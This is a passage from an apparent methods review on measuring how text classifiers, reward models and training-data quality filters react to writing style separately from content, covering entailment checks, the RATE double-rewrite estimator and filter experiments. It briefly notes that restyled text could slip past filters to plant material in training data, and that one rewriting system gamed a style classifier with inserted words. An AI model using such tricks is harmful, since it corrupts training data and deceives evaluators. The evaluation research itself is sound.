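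Entailment models automate part of this work. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The copy has added nothing if the original entails it, and has dropped nothing if it entails the original, so a tester needs to check both directions. Suppose the original says "about 8% shorter" and the copy says "a bit shorter". The original entails the copy, so checking only that direction would miss the lost figure. The reverse check catches it, because "a bit shorter" doesn't entail "about 8% shorter". If the copy changes "no consistent benefit" to "no point", the check from original to copy fails, because mixed evidence doesn't entail that there is no benefit at all.

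Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured consistency in both directions with the AlignScore model and averaged the two scores. The averages ranged from 0.895 for the hesitant copies to 0.982 for the copies in non-native style, where 1 is the maximum. Deleting hedges and intensifiers before the comparison raised the lowest score to 0.935, so these words accounted for only about two fifths of its shortfall from 1. Reporting the two directions separately is better, because an average of 0.895 could come from 0.99 in one direction and 0.80 in the other.

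Embedding similarity is a much less sensitive check. In the same experiment, it was at least 0.997 for all four kinds of copy, including the hesitant ones. This was partly because 57% to 80% of the sentences were identical to the originals, so the changed sentences had little effect on the average. For long texts, the lowest-scoring sentences are more useful than the mean.

People who know the subject should back up the automatic checks. These graders should not know where a text came from or which version is the original, and they should read the claim lists in plain, uniform wording so that the register of the text doesn't sway them. They should judge whether the two versions make the same claims, because two texts can address the same task and make opposite claims. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of chatbot prompts rewritten in gender-associated styles, asked only whether the task stayed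 the same, which was the right question for that study. Raters judged that it did in 57 of 60 pairs, but with so few pairs, that 95% result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%.

To test whether the rewriting model repairs errors, an expert can insert a known error into each of a set of texts. The model then rewrites the texts, and someone checks whether the errors remain. The planted errors should resemble those in the real sample and include bad inferences as well as wrong facts. They should also vary in how obvious they are, since a model may correct a glaring mistake and miss a subtle one. A clumsily planted error can spoil the check. In one altered answer from Feuer and colleagues, the reader is told to format data inconsistently "to facilitate easy querying", an obvious contradiction that a model could easily correct. The test also needs enough planted errors, because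 even if all of 60 survive, the true repair rate could still be as high as 5%.

Dropping a text when its copy fails a check skews the sample, because the texts that remain would be those whose errors the model didn't detect or whose claims were easy to reword. It is better to retry the rewrite or correct the copy by hand, and to report how many texts never passed. The tester should make these decisions before seeing any scores from the classifier under test.

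### Checking the register

A copy can also fail by changing too little. The simplest check is to count the features the instruction was meant to change. For example, the confident papers of Macharla Vasu and colleagues had 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words, and the hesitant ones had 13.6. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of language models that improve arguments, provides 57 automatic measures, from word choice to meaning. These can also detect unrequested changes.

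A style classifier scores the text as a whole, but small edits can fool it. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, one system learned to insert the word "doctors" or "eg" and change almost nothing else. Its style accuracy was over 90%, and it also scored well on fluency and overlap with the reference texts. Cao and colleagues concluded that human checking was still necessary.

A style classifier may also respond to content, as Liu and colleagues found with Bible translations, and that would defeat its purpose here. They define content overlap as

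α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where C is the identity of a passage, S is the style label, I is the information that one gives about the other, and H is the total uncertainty about the label. In their design, α is simply the share of each translation's passages that also appear in the others. At α = 0, each translation has its own passages, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the passage. At α = 1, all translations have the same passages, and only wording can help.

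With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 correctly labeled 94.9% of new texts when the two styles again had different passages, but only 55.3%, barely above chance, when both styles had the same passages. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 86% and 89% at every level of overlap. Liu and colleagues also tried to match passages across translations using only the classifiers' internal representations. This worked more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time for those trained at α = 1, so the α = 1 classifiers had discarded most of the content.

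A register classifier trained on journal articles and forum posts is close to the α = 0 case. It might reject a fully casual copy of an article because the subject matter is still that of a journal. Training it on both versions of the same texts fixes this. Those versions should not come from the rewriting model it will check, or the classifier will learn to treat that model's output as the standard for expert register and accept whatever the model produces. Human-written pairs such as those from the Merck Manuals avoid the problem. The size of the drop may not carry over, however, because Liu and colleagues tested one type of classifier, on one book, and deliberately left out translations that were too easy to tell apart. Journals and forums differ more than those translations did, so a classifier may rely less on content.

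### Rewriting a text into its own register

Language models leave traces in the text they rewrite. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when models from three providers rewrote personal stories, the rewrites had fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") and first-person pronouns than the originals, and their words were longer and more varied. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced these changes by only about a third. If the classifier under test responds to such traces, comparing an original with its rewrite won't separate their effect from that of register.

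As a control, the same model rewrites each text in the register it already has, under otherwise identical instructions, so a casual post becomes another casual post. Since neither content nor register should change, any change in score comes from the rewriting itself. In the earlier example of a model that fixes typos, the weak text's expert copy scores 1.1 and its casual copy scores −1.5. Both copies contain the typo fixes, so the difference between them, 2.6, is the true style effect.

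The peer-review experiment suggests that rewriting can lower scores substantially. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average of 5.29 out of 10, the confident versions 4.74 and the hesitant versions 4.52. Comparing only the originals with the hesitant versions would put the effect of hesitant wording at 0.77 points, but the two rewrites differ by only 0.22. The originals were not a true same-register control, because their confidence varied naturally. The rewriting instructions also required deleting every mention of an appendix, which may have lowered the rewrites' scores.

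The same-register copy used as a control may not stay in its register. *Voice Under Revision* describes a pull towards a common register. Informal Reddit stories changed more than recollections that were already fairly formal, and contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in the formal recollections. A "casual" copy of a casual post may therefore come out half formal, and subtracting its score would remove part of the real style effect. So the same-register copies need to pass the register check too. The double-rewrite correction is similar to this control, but it starts from the style-swapped copy and rewrites it back.

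## Correcting for unwanted changes by rewriting twice

The score difference between an original and its style-swapped copy reflects the rewriting model's corrections and habits of phrasing as well as the change in register. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to remove the effect of those other changes. The model rewrites each text in the other register, then rewrites that copy back into the original register, and the tester compares the two rewrites. Since both come from the model, both should have the corrected spelling and the model's phrasing.

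### The procedure and its estimators

For a style-swap test, the steps are:

1. Rewrite each original in the other register.
2. Rewrite that copy back into the register of the original, using the same model and the same rules. The model works from the copy alone and doesn't see the original.
3. Score both rewrites.
4. Subtract the casual rewrite's score from the expert rewrite's score, then average the differences.

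Write f for the classifier's log-odds score, E(y) for a rewrite of text y in expert register, and C(y) for a rewrite in casual register. With n_E texts that began expert and n_C that began casual, the estimates are:

| Texts | Estimated style effect |
|---|---|
| Began expert | D_E = average of f(E(C(y))) − f(C(y)) |
| Began casual | D_C = average of f(E(y)) − f(C(E(y))) |
| All | (n_E × D_E + n_C × D_C) / (n_E + n_C) |

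None of these includes the original's score. In the style-swap test, the originally expert texts have strong content and the originally casual texts have weak content, so D_E is the style effect for strong content and D_C is the style effect for weak content.

The second rewrite doubles the computing cost, but the total is still small and will be far less than the cost of checking the copies by hand. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite.

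### Why the errors cancel

Describe a text by its register r (1 for expert, 0 for casual), its content c, and u, which stands for everything else that a rewrite might change, such as spelling and layout. RATE rests on two assumptions:

- **Errors don't depend on direction.** The spelling, layout and so on of a rewrite are a random draw from one distribution P, whether the model was asked for expert or casual prose. In symbols, u ~ P for every rewrite.
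- **Errors add to the score.** Their effect on the score is the same in either register and for any content. In symbols, f(r, c, u) = g(r, c) + h(u).

Now take a text that began expert, with other features u₀. Let u₁ and u₂ be those of its first and second rewrites.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original (expert) | g(1, c) + h(u₀) |
| First rewrite (casual) | g(0, c) + h(u₁) |
| Second rewrite (expert) | g(1, c) + h(u₂) |

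Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives the true style effect, g(1, c) − g(0, c), plus h(u₀) − h(u₁). This remainder is the negative of the effect that the model's tidying has on the score, and a larger sample won't shrink it. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives the same style effect plus h(u₂) − h(u₁), which averages to zero because u₁ and u₂ come from the same distribution. The same argument applies to texts that began casual, with the registers exchanged.

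The model need not make the same error every time. If it fixes typos in a random 70% of its rewrites in both directions, the averages still cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded scores, the estimates are correct on average and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Log-odds are unbounded, but finite variance is enough. They claim only that the theorem shows imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer under some conditions.

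The second assumption is another reason to work in log-odds, because an error that adds the same amount to every log-odds score changes some probabilities more than others. If the first assumption holds but errors interact with register even in log-odds, RATE still measures the effect of register in text as tidy as the model's own, which may differ from the effect in messy web text.

### Tests with a known answer

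The experiments in *RATE* used a sentiment classifier and reward models trained on preferences. None used a classifier trained on source labels, but the algebra doesn't depend on the kind of label.

In the first experiment, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on a reward model's score. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also fixed the typos. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0 points for an opening vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of zero. Over the whole sample, the single-rewrite estimate and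 the simple difference in average scores both became more negative as the number of typos grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The second experiment measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier. Half of the positive reviews were long in the most balanced sample, and all of them were in the most extreme one. The correction made less difference here. Both single and double rewrites gave an effect near zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation between length and positive sentiment rose. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive, while varying its correlation with complexity. Both estimates stayed roughly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was steadier.

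The vowel test is a much easier case for RATE than register. Changing an opening word has nothing to do with spelling, and GPT-4o corrected nearly all typos when rewriting in either direction, so the first assumption held almost automatically.

### Length bias in public reward models

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading public reward models, where the true effects are unknown. The naive method, which compares the average scores of texts with and without an attribute, gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. One model, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including one toward length. By RATE's estimate, its length bias had shrunk less than the naive comparison implied,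 and it may have started to penalise complexity.

The published samples suggest that rewriting twice may understate the effect of length. One short answer, which lists the advantages of solid-state drives, scores 0.134. The lengthened version scores 0.174 and the shortened version of that scores 0.163, so the estimated effect of length falls from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. Part of this drop comes from removing the effect of better layout, which RATE is right to do. But the shortened version also keeps an explanation that the original lacked (small drives suit compact devices), and it spends more words on that point than the original did. The two rewrites may therefore differ less in length than naturally long and short answers do.

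### The four cells with two rewrites

Suppose that, in the worked example with invented scores, the forum posts contain typos that lower their scores by 0.8, while the journal articles have none. The rewriting model's only error is that it fixes the typos.

| | Weak content | Strong content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.8 (casual) | 2.4 (expert) |
| First rewrite | 0.6 (expert) | −0.2 (casual) |
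| Second rewrite | −2.0 (casual) | 2.4 (expert) |
| Style effect from original and first rewrite | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Style effect from the two rewrites | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Averaging the two directions removed the error in the earlier example, where every copy gained the same 0.5. It fails here because only the posts had typos to fix, so the single-rewrite average is 3.0. Double rewriting gives 2.6 in both columns.

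The content effect needs the correction too. In casual register, the original posts score 2.6 below the casual copies of the articles, but typos account for 0.8 of that. With rewrites in all four cells, the content effect is 1.8 in either register. The tester should still measure the natural gap on the originals, because it describes the texts the classifier will score in use. That gap is now 5.2, made up of 2.6 for register, 1.8 for content and 0.8 for typos. The tester needs only the first rewrites to count how often weak content in expert style outscores strong content in casual style.

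### Where register strains the assumptions

As the vitamin C passages showed, a model tends to add definitions and caveats when it writes in expert style and to drop qualifications when it writes casually. These errors depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first assumption.

RATE estimates the effect of style as the change in score from the first rewrite to the second, with the sign reversed when the second rewrite is the casual one. Unwanted changes that the first rewrite makes and the second leaves alone are in both versions, so they cancel out. For example, if the first rewrite fixes a typo, the typo is missing from both versions. But if the second rewrite adds or removes content, RATE attributes the resulting change in score to style.

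Suppose that in the example every expert rewrite adds content worth 0.4, and every casual rewrite removes content worth 0.6.

| Style effect | Weak content | Strong content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| From original and first rewrite | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| From the two rewrites | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The second rewrite has removed the error due to typos, but the average is still 0.5 too high. Without typos, single rewriting would have given the same excess, so double rewriting does not reduce this kind of error on average. A classifier that ignored register would still appear to have a style effect of 0.5. The content effect calculated from the four rewritten cells also falls, from 1.8 to an average of 1.3, because the added material improves the weak texts and the lost material weakens the strong ones. Style's share of the gap between the strong expert and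 weak casual rewrites rises from 59% to 70%.

Real rewrites show both kinds of change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewriting to study how models trained on preferences respond to jargon and other features. GPT-4o added jargon to an answer, then rewrote the result to produce the plain version. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the jargon pairs, and favoured jargon more than people did. In the paper's example, the plain sentence says that exercise helps maintain a healthy blood pressure and weight, and the jargon version adds a mechanism, the breakdown of fat in fat cells. If the second rewrite drops such a mechanism, the measured preference for jargon includes a preference for the extra information. The paper also started only from plain answers, so its design cannot show whether the effect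 would differ for texts that originally contained jargon.

Losing a detail can be harmless to the comparison if the second rewrite doesn't restore it. In a sample from Reber and colleagues, the original describes a drug that "reversibly inhibits" a chemical binding. The first rewrite, which is simpler, has "stops", and the second has "inhibits". Both rewrites lack "reversibly", so its loss affects them equally. In a more extreme sample, a summary of treatment options for anxiety became "There are pills and talking", and the second rewrite only asked the reader for more details. The instruction was to change helpfulness, so some loss of content was intended, but the sample shows how little a second rewrite can recover. The tester then compares texts with much less content than the one they set out to study.

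Incomplete rewriting biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If the casual rewrites go only four-fifths of the way to casual register, a style effect of 2.6 is measured as about 2.1. Some texts barely change. One HelpSteer sample, about Jesus at a well, has the same opening and the same score in all three versions, so it adds a zero to the average. Leaked content and incomplete rewriting can offset each other, so a plausible total is not evidence that either is absent.

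#### First and second rewrites may differ

The proof also assumes that the errors of the first and second rewrites come from the same distribution, although the first rewrite starts from a person's text and the second from a machine's. Repeated rewriting changes text systematically. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that properties such as positivity, difficulty and length drift towards particular values as text passes from model to model. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that successive paraphrases settle into a small set of recurring versions. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), chains of rewrites of 30 news documents moved quickly away from the originals, even though the instruction was to preserve the full meaning. These chains are much longer than two steps, so they show that errors can accumulate but not how much error a second rewrite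 adds.

The two-way design gives some protection if the second rewrite raises every score by a further amount d. For texts that began expert, the second rewrite is the expert version, so D_E rises by d. For texts that began casual, it is the casual version, so D_C falls by d. With equal numbers of each, these changes cancel in the average, but the interaction between style and content is wrong by 2d.

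### Checks for errors that don't cancel

Reber and colleagues compared the score distributions of originals and second rewrites, which should match if only the target attribute changed. The distributions differed for a set of chatbot answers rewritten for sentiment, which showed that single rewrites would be biased. A match would not have shown that single rewrites were unbiased. If the first rewrite adds a definition and the second deletes it, the text returns to its original score, but the definition still distorts any comparison that uses the first rewrite.

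A third rewrite tests whether errors accumulate. The model would rewrite a casual post in the expert style, then back to casual, then to expert again. The two expert versions should have the same average score. If they differ, the errors depend on how many times the model has rewritten the text. This check also misses content that the model adds in one rewrite and removes in equal amounts in the next.

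Another check is to resample the texts so that register is more strongly or more weakly correlated with, say, typos or length. If errors from the originals are affecting the estimate, it will change. This check won't detect an effect that stays the same size across resamples, which would leave the estimate stable but wrong.

The tester can detect a balanced leak only by checking the content itself, so the claim checks should cover the two rewrites that enter the subtraction, not just the original and its first copy. The tester should also count additions and losses separately for each direction. *RewardExplainer* (2026) offers a partial example. It has a language model add or remove a feature, then has two language-model judges rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 for changing that feature and little else. However, one judge is the same model that wrote the rewrites, and a rating gives less information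 than a list of changed claims. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) also has a language model flag invented figures and false statements in rewritten transcripts, which would catch some additions but not omissions.

Grading the content can turn such a list into an estimate of the bias. Graders grade both rewrites of each text, seeing only a plain list of the claims in each. If the expert versions are better by a quarter of the distance between weak and strong content, and the content effect is 1.8, leakage accounts for about 0.45 of the measured style effect, assuming the score rises linearly with the grade. Where possible, it is better to prevent the leak by supplying a list of the claims in the first rewrite and requiring the second to keep exactly those.

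### Criticism of single edits, and other remedies

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, object to how researchers interpret edited texts of any kind. Any edit changes wording along with the intended attribute, and language models react to almost any change of wording. When they swapped a patient's gender in medical exam questions, a model changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. When they used this baseline to reanalyse a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. They note that small samples limited these tests, and that the baseline is too demanding when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning.

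RATE's average is less affected by this problem than a flip rate. If a classifier reacts erratically to rewording, the changes in its score tend to cancel in an average of signed differences, but any one of them can still push a text across the threshold. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, changing a biography from male to female lowered a model's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. A tester who reports flip rates should therefore also report how often the decision flips under a paraphrase that keeps the same register and changes as many words as the swap does. The amount of rewording has to match because heavier rewording causes more flips. For one question about home care, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed words grew from 5% to 60%.

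Another remedy is to keep revising a rewrite until it has no known faults. Ravuru and Srivastava send a failed edit back to the model with feedback and a list of other misleading cues to avoid. They don't count replacing a cue with a near-synonym as removing it. This works for faults that the tester can list in advance. RATE doesn't need a list, but it corrects only errors that affect both rewrites equally. A careful tester could use revision to fix changes to the claims, and double rewriting to correct for other changes the model tends to make.

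Researchers who use rewrites to improve a judge, rather than to measure it, often rewrite each text only once. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) accepts imperfect rewrites as training data because perfect ones can't be produced. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) compare the scores that a panel of language models gives to originals and rewrites, then reduce the panel's sensitivity to whatever changed. They keep only pairs that pass automatic checks, and their analysis shows that systematic errors must be small compared with the effect of the intended changes for this to work. Rewrites that also fix typos make the panel less sensitive to typos, which may do no harm, but rewrites that drop claims make it less sensitive to content.

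## Results for filters that select training text

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran roughly half of a style-swap test on three quality filters, since they rewrote texts in only one direction. All three filters were trained on language models' ratings of educational value. The evidence on filters trained on source labels comes from comparing natural texts, which makes it harder to separate style from topic and content quality.

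### Web pages in the style of Wikipedia

The experiment used 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model rewrote each page as a Wikipedia-style article, and three filters scored both versions on a scale from about 0 to 5. The filters were FineWeb-Edu and two from Nvidia, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron.

| Filter | Average score, originals | Average score, copies | Rise | Copies that pass at 3 although the original scored 2 or less |
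|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is uncertain. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give about 7% in their abstract but 6% in their results, where they report "over 7%" only for NemoCurator Mixtral. They don't explain the difference. The 6% figure is probably more reliable, since it appears beside the results for the other two filters.

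Even 6% may matter a lot. The original pages have an average score of 1.19, so probably only a small minority of them reach 3, and the newly admitted copies could make up a large part of everything that passes.

The average rise in scores is a poor guide to which filter is safest. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose least, but at a threshold of 3 it admitted more low-scoring pages than NemoCurator Nemotron. At a threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu still admitted about 1% of the copies, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider it the worst of the three at keeping such pages out of the top range.

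Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also publish three examples with FineWeb-Edu's scores. A short review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, and an invitation to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A classroom exercise on binary code, which already scored 4.17, dropped to 4.15. The tea review is the clearest example, because the copy is still a tea review and is no more useful to a teacher than the original. Its score of 2.76 would pass a threshold of 3 only if the filter's user rounds scores to whole numbers. They warn that someone could plant text in a training set by getting it past a filter in this way.

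To see whether the effect depended on subject matter, they used another classifier to sort FineWeb into 26 subject areas and took 20,000 pages from each. They ran this test only with FineWeb-Edu. Scores before rewriting differed widely between areas, with science near the top, but the copies scored higher on average than the originals in every area. In books and literature, roughly three quarters of the copies scored near or above the median original. So the overall rise doesn't come from a few unusual topics.

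### What else could raise the scores

Some of the rise probably comes from tidying the text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had no rewrites that kept the original register, so they couldn't separate this effect from that of an encyclopaedic tone. They also don't report checking that the rewritten copies kept the original claims.

The filters' limited input window could also contribute. All three are built on the same small language model, which takes at most 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. If a long page opens with chat, the useful part may fall outside the window. A Wikipedia-style article puts the main facts first, so its opening may score higher even if the page as a whole contains nothing new. The instruction to stay within 10% of the original length limits how much a rewrite can condense, but it doesn't stop the rewriter from moving material forward. Repeating the analysis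 on pages where both versions fit in the window would test this explanation. The tea review fits easily, so the window can't explain its rise.

A third possibility is that the filters reward clear writing because their makers wanted them to. The instructions for rating pages, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint, award the fourth point partly for "a clear and consistent writing style" and describe two-point pages as possibly disorganised or incoherent. Even a filter that copied these ratings perfectly would therefore respond to some kinds of rewriting. But the instructions also require relevance to school subjects, and rewriting a tea review in better prose does not make it relevant to them.

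#### People against the language model

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested whether the problem came from the filters or from the ratings used to train them. Three master's students graded each of 100 documents using the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B, a model similar to the one that rated pages for FineWeb-Edu. On average, the students' grades were 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that a significant part of the problem comes from the ratings.

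The sample makes this hard to judge. It consists of documents whose filter scores had changed most under rewriting, balanced so that each level of the language model's ratings appeared equally often. High ratings are rare among ordinary web pages, so a balanced sample contains far more of them than a random one. Some of those pages have high ratings only because the model overrated them. Human grades would then average lower than the model's ratings even if the model's errors were random and unrelated to style. The figure also doesn't measure how a typical page would fare.

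A more direct test would have the language model rate both versions of each page. If its ratings rose as much as the filter's scores, the filter would have inherited the style effect from the language model. If its ratings stayed the same, the small filter would have learned a shortcut that the language model doesn't use.

Some independent evidence indicates that filters of this family admit poor content. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia language model, the developers translated web pages from nine languages into English and then filtered them with a set of quality classifiers. After training had begun, they found that some uninformative pages, such as ads and everyday conversations, had received high scores. Translation rewords a text much as a rewrite does, so style could have affected the scores. But the report doesn't give the number of such pages or compare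 their scores with those of similar pages originally written in English.

### Filters trained on source labels

The filters that Gururangan and colleagues and Nait Saada and colleagues studied did learn from source labels. But neither group rewrote any texts.

Gururangan and colleagues compared their copy of the GPT-3 filter with three human standards. The first was the reliability of news outlets. A test for a difference in scores between reliable and unreliable outlets gave p = 0.085, so a small difference may exist, but many articles from unreliable outlets scored high. The second was grades in an English exam. With the exam question held constant, essays with the top grades scored about 3 points higher than those with middle grades, on a scale of 0 to 100, and essays with the lowest grades scored about 4 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

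The third comparison used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The filter scored the poetry and plays lower than the nonfiction and novels, and lower than fan fiction. This makes sense if the filter recognises the kinds of prose common in its curated sources. The result is weaker evidence about content quality as defined here, since a poem's merit rarely depends on whether its claims are true and well reasoned.

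They also looked at whose writing the filter scores higher, using newspapers from 968 American high schools. Scores were modestly higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Scores were about 1 point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the percentage of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation in average scores. Students at well-funded schools may write more formally, cover different topics or do better reporting, and we can't tell from these data which of these raised the scores.

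Topic is a serious alternative explanation in all such comparisons. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied several filters to a page from each of 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. The paper trained four filters against the same sample of ordinary web text and changed only the curated source, for example Wikipedia alone or pages that Reddit users had linked to. Some of these filters selected largely by subject area, and so removed the pages of people in different occupations at different rates.

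#### Shortcuts depend on the pair of sources

Nait Saada and colleagues found one shortcut, text length, that has little to do with topic. When their curated source was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT models, the classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than ordinary web pages, so length helped to identify the source. A classifier trained with another curated source, KnowledgePile, did not have this bias, and the GPT-3 replica gave higher scores to longer texts.

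The researchers tried to remove the shortcut by changing the lengths of the training texts. Changing only the OpenOrca texts did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when they also drew shorter texts from the web, so that length no longer distinguished the two sources. This account follows their figure caption, while their main text mentions only a minimum length for the OpenOrca texts. Length is unusually easy to balance because a computer can count it. Balancing register would require a reliable measure of it or rewritten copies of the texts.

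Even the direction of a style effect is hard to predict for the DCLM filter. Half of its positive examples are forum explanations in simple terms, so an expert style might lower a page's score. A journal article rewritten as a friendly explanation could score higher than the original.

### What the filters select

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a filter finds the web pages most like the curated source, as developers often assume. They trained small models on ever stricter selections and measured how well each model predicted the curated texts. Prediction usually improved at first and then got worse. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile as curated sources, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the curated texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages, but generally did better on school science questions.

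The explanation follows from the likelihood ratio. Write r(x) for p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x), and suppose the filter keeps web texts with r(x) of at least τ. Since p_LQ(x) equals p_HQ(x) / r(x), the kept texts have the distribution

p_kept(x) ∝ p_HQ(x) / r(x) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

This is the curated source reweighted, with zero weight on any text that could easily have come from the ordinary web. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed the pattern by sorting KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models kept improving at predicting the highest-scoring group and became much worse at predicting the lowest.

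Good but casual writing could easily fall into that lowest group, because it looks like an ordinary web page even when it comes from the curated source. Nait Saada and colleagues note that the group probably also contains a lot of poor text, since much of the web is noisy. Removing the group improved results on their benchmarks. In one experiment, they used OpenOrca to select the best 20% of a web collection, which was enough text to train on directly as a new curated source. A model trained on this source reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the new source to train a filter, and accuracy rose to 53.8% with the top 1% of what that filter selected.

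They conclude that filters are most useful for removing bad text at scale, and much less useful for picking out a small set of excellent pages. If they are right, a style effect does the most harm when the threshold is strict, because the choice is then among acceptable pages and register can determine which ones are kept.

#### A test of whether the score tracks quality

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a definition of data quality that needs no human judgement. Take two collections of text, A and B, and train one model on each. A is better than B, in their sense, if the model trained on A predicts B's texts at least as well as the model trained on B does:

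L(θ_A, B) ≤ L(θ_B, B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the trained models, and L is the average error in predicting the next token of a text in B. With perfect training this could hardly happen, since B itself should be the best training data for predicting B. But real training is imperfect, and noisy text can slow it so much that training on cleaner text works better even for predicting noisy text.

Nait Saada and colleagues first tried the test on collections with the word order scrambled in some documents. As they had hoped, models trained on less scrambled collections mostly did better on the more scrambled ones. The pattern disappeared when they sorted web pages by the scores of a filter trained with OpenOrca. Models trained on pages with average scores predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30%, but they also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top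 5%. The researchers suggest that the average pages may be more varied. They take the result to mean that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject than to a measure of quality.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the test can't confirm it. A true sentence and a false one in the same kind of prose are about equally easy to predict, so a score that measured content quality perfectly might fail this test too. Scrambled words are also a far cruder defect than a bad argument. The result is evidence against the idea that the highest-scoring pages are the best for all training, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from style.

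### Whether a filter should reward clear style

A defender of these filters could accept that rewriting raises scores and still argue that a style effect of zero is the wrong goal. A quality filter is meant to select text that produces good language models. If a model learns more from a well-organised page than from a rambling one that makes the same claims, the well-organised page should score higher.

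Experiments on rewritten training text give this argument some support. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a small language model paraphrase pages from C4, a noisy web collection. Models with about 1.3 billion parameters trained on an equal mix of originals and paraphrases averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4% for models trained only on the originals. Maini and colleagues conclude that style alone can bring large gains.

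The gains on these tests, however, came from paraphrases written as questions and answers. In a smaller experiment, models trained on originals plus question-and-answer paraphrases averaged 48.4%, compared with 46.7% for those trained on originals plus Wikipedia-style paraphrases. On tests of specialised knowledge, the averages were 45.0% and 40.8%. Some of the benefit may come from practising the format, since the tests themselves consist of questions. Wikipedia-style paraphrases did help models predict some other kinds of text, but no single style was best for all of them. If usefulness depends on matching the style of a later task, a filter can't select for it by always preferring encyclopaedic prose.

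The paraphrases may also have changed the content. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores rose from 34.1% to 40.6% with the mixture, and to 44.0% with paraphrases alone. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions. Without TruthfulQA, the mixture's average gain falls from about 2.0 points to 1.4.

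#### Rewriting after filtering

Even if clearer wording does make better training text, a developer can add it by rewriting the pages after choosing them. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), from which two of the filters in the Wikipedia-style experiment derive, combines filtering with rewriting. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the developers at first rewrote only the pages that their classifiers had rated high quality. They later also rewrote pages from the next level down, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

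In this kind of pipeline, the filter runs on the original pages, and the language model trains partly on rewritten versions. A filter that favors polished style can discard sound but casual pages that the rewriter could have fixed, and keep well-written pages that have no useful content to rewrite. So if the developer plans to rewrite pages, the evidence that rewriting helps is also a reason for the filter to ignore style.

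Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, tested how much the benefit of rewriting depends on the source. They started with Portuguese web pages that classifiers trained on GPT-4o's ratings had scored for educational and scientific value. They took one high-scoring set and one low-scoring set, each of 10 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter language model rewrote every page in four styles: simple, encyclopaedic, technical, and question and answer. They then continued training two English-centred models on each set, with and without the rewrites, and tested them on 44 Portuguese tasks. The table gives each model's best score, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

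| Training text | 7-billion-parameter model | 1.1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring pages with rewrites | 41.0 | 15.1 |
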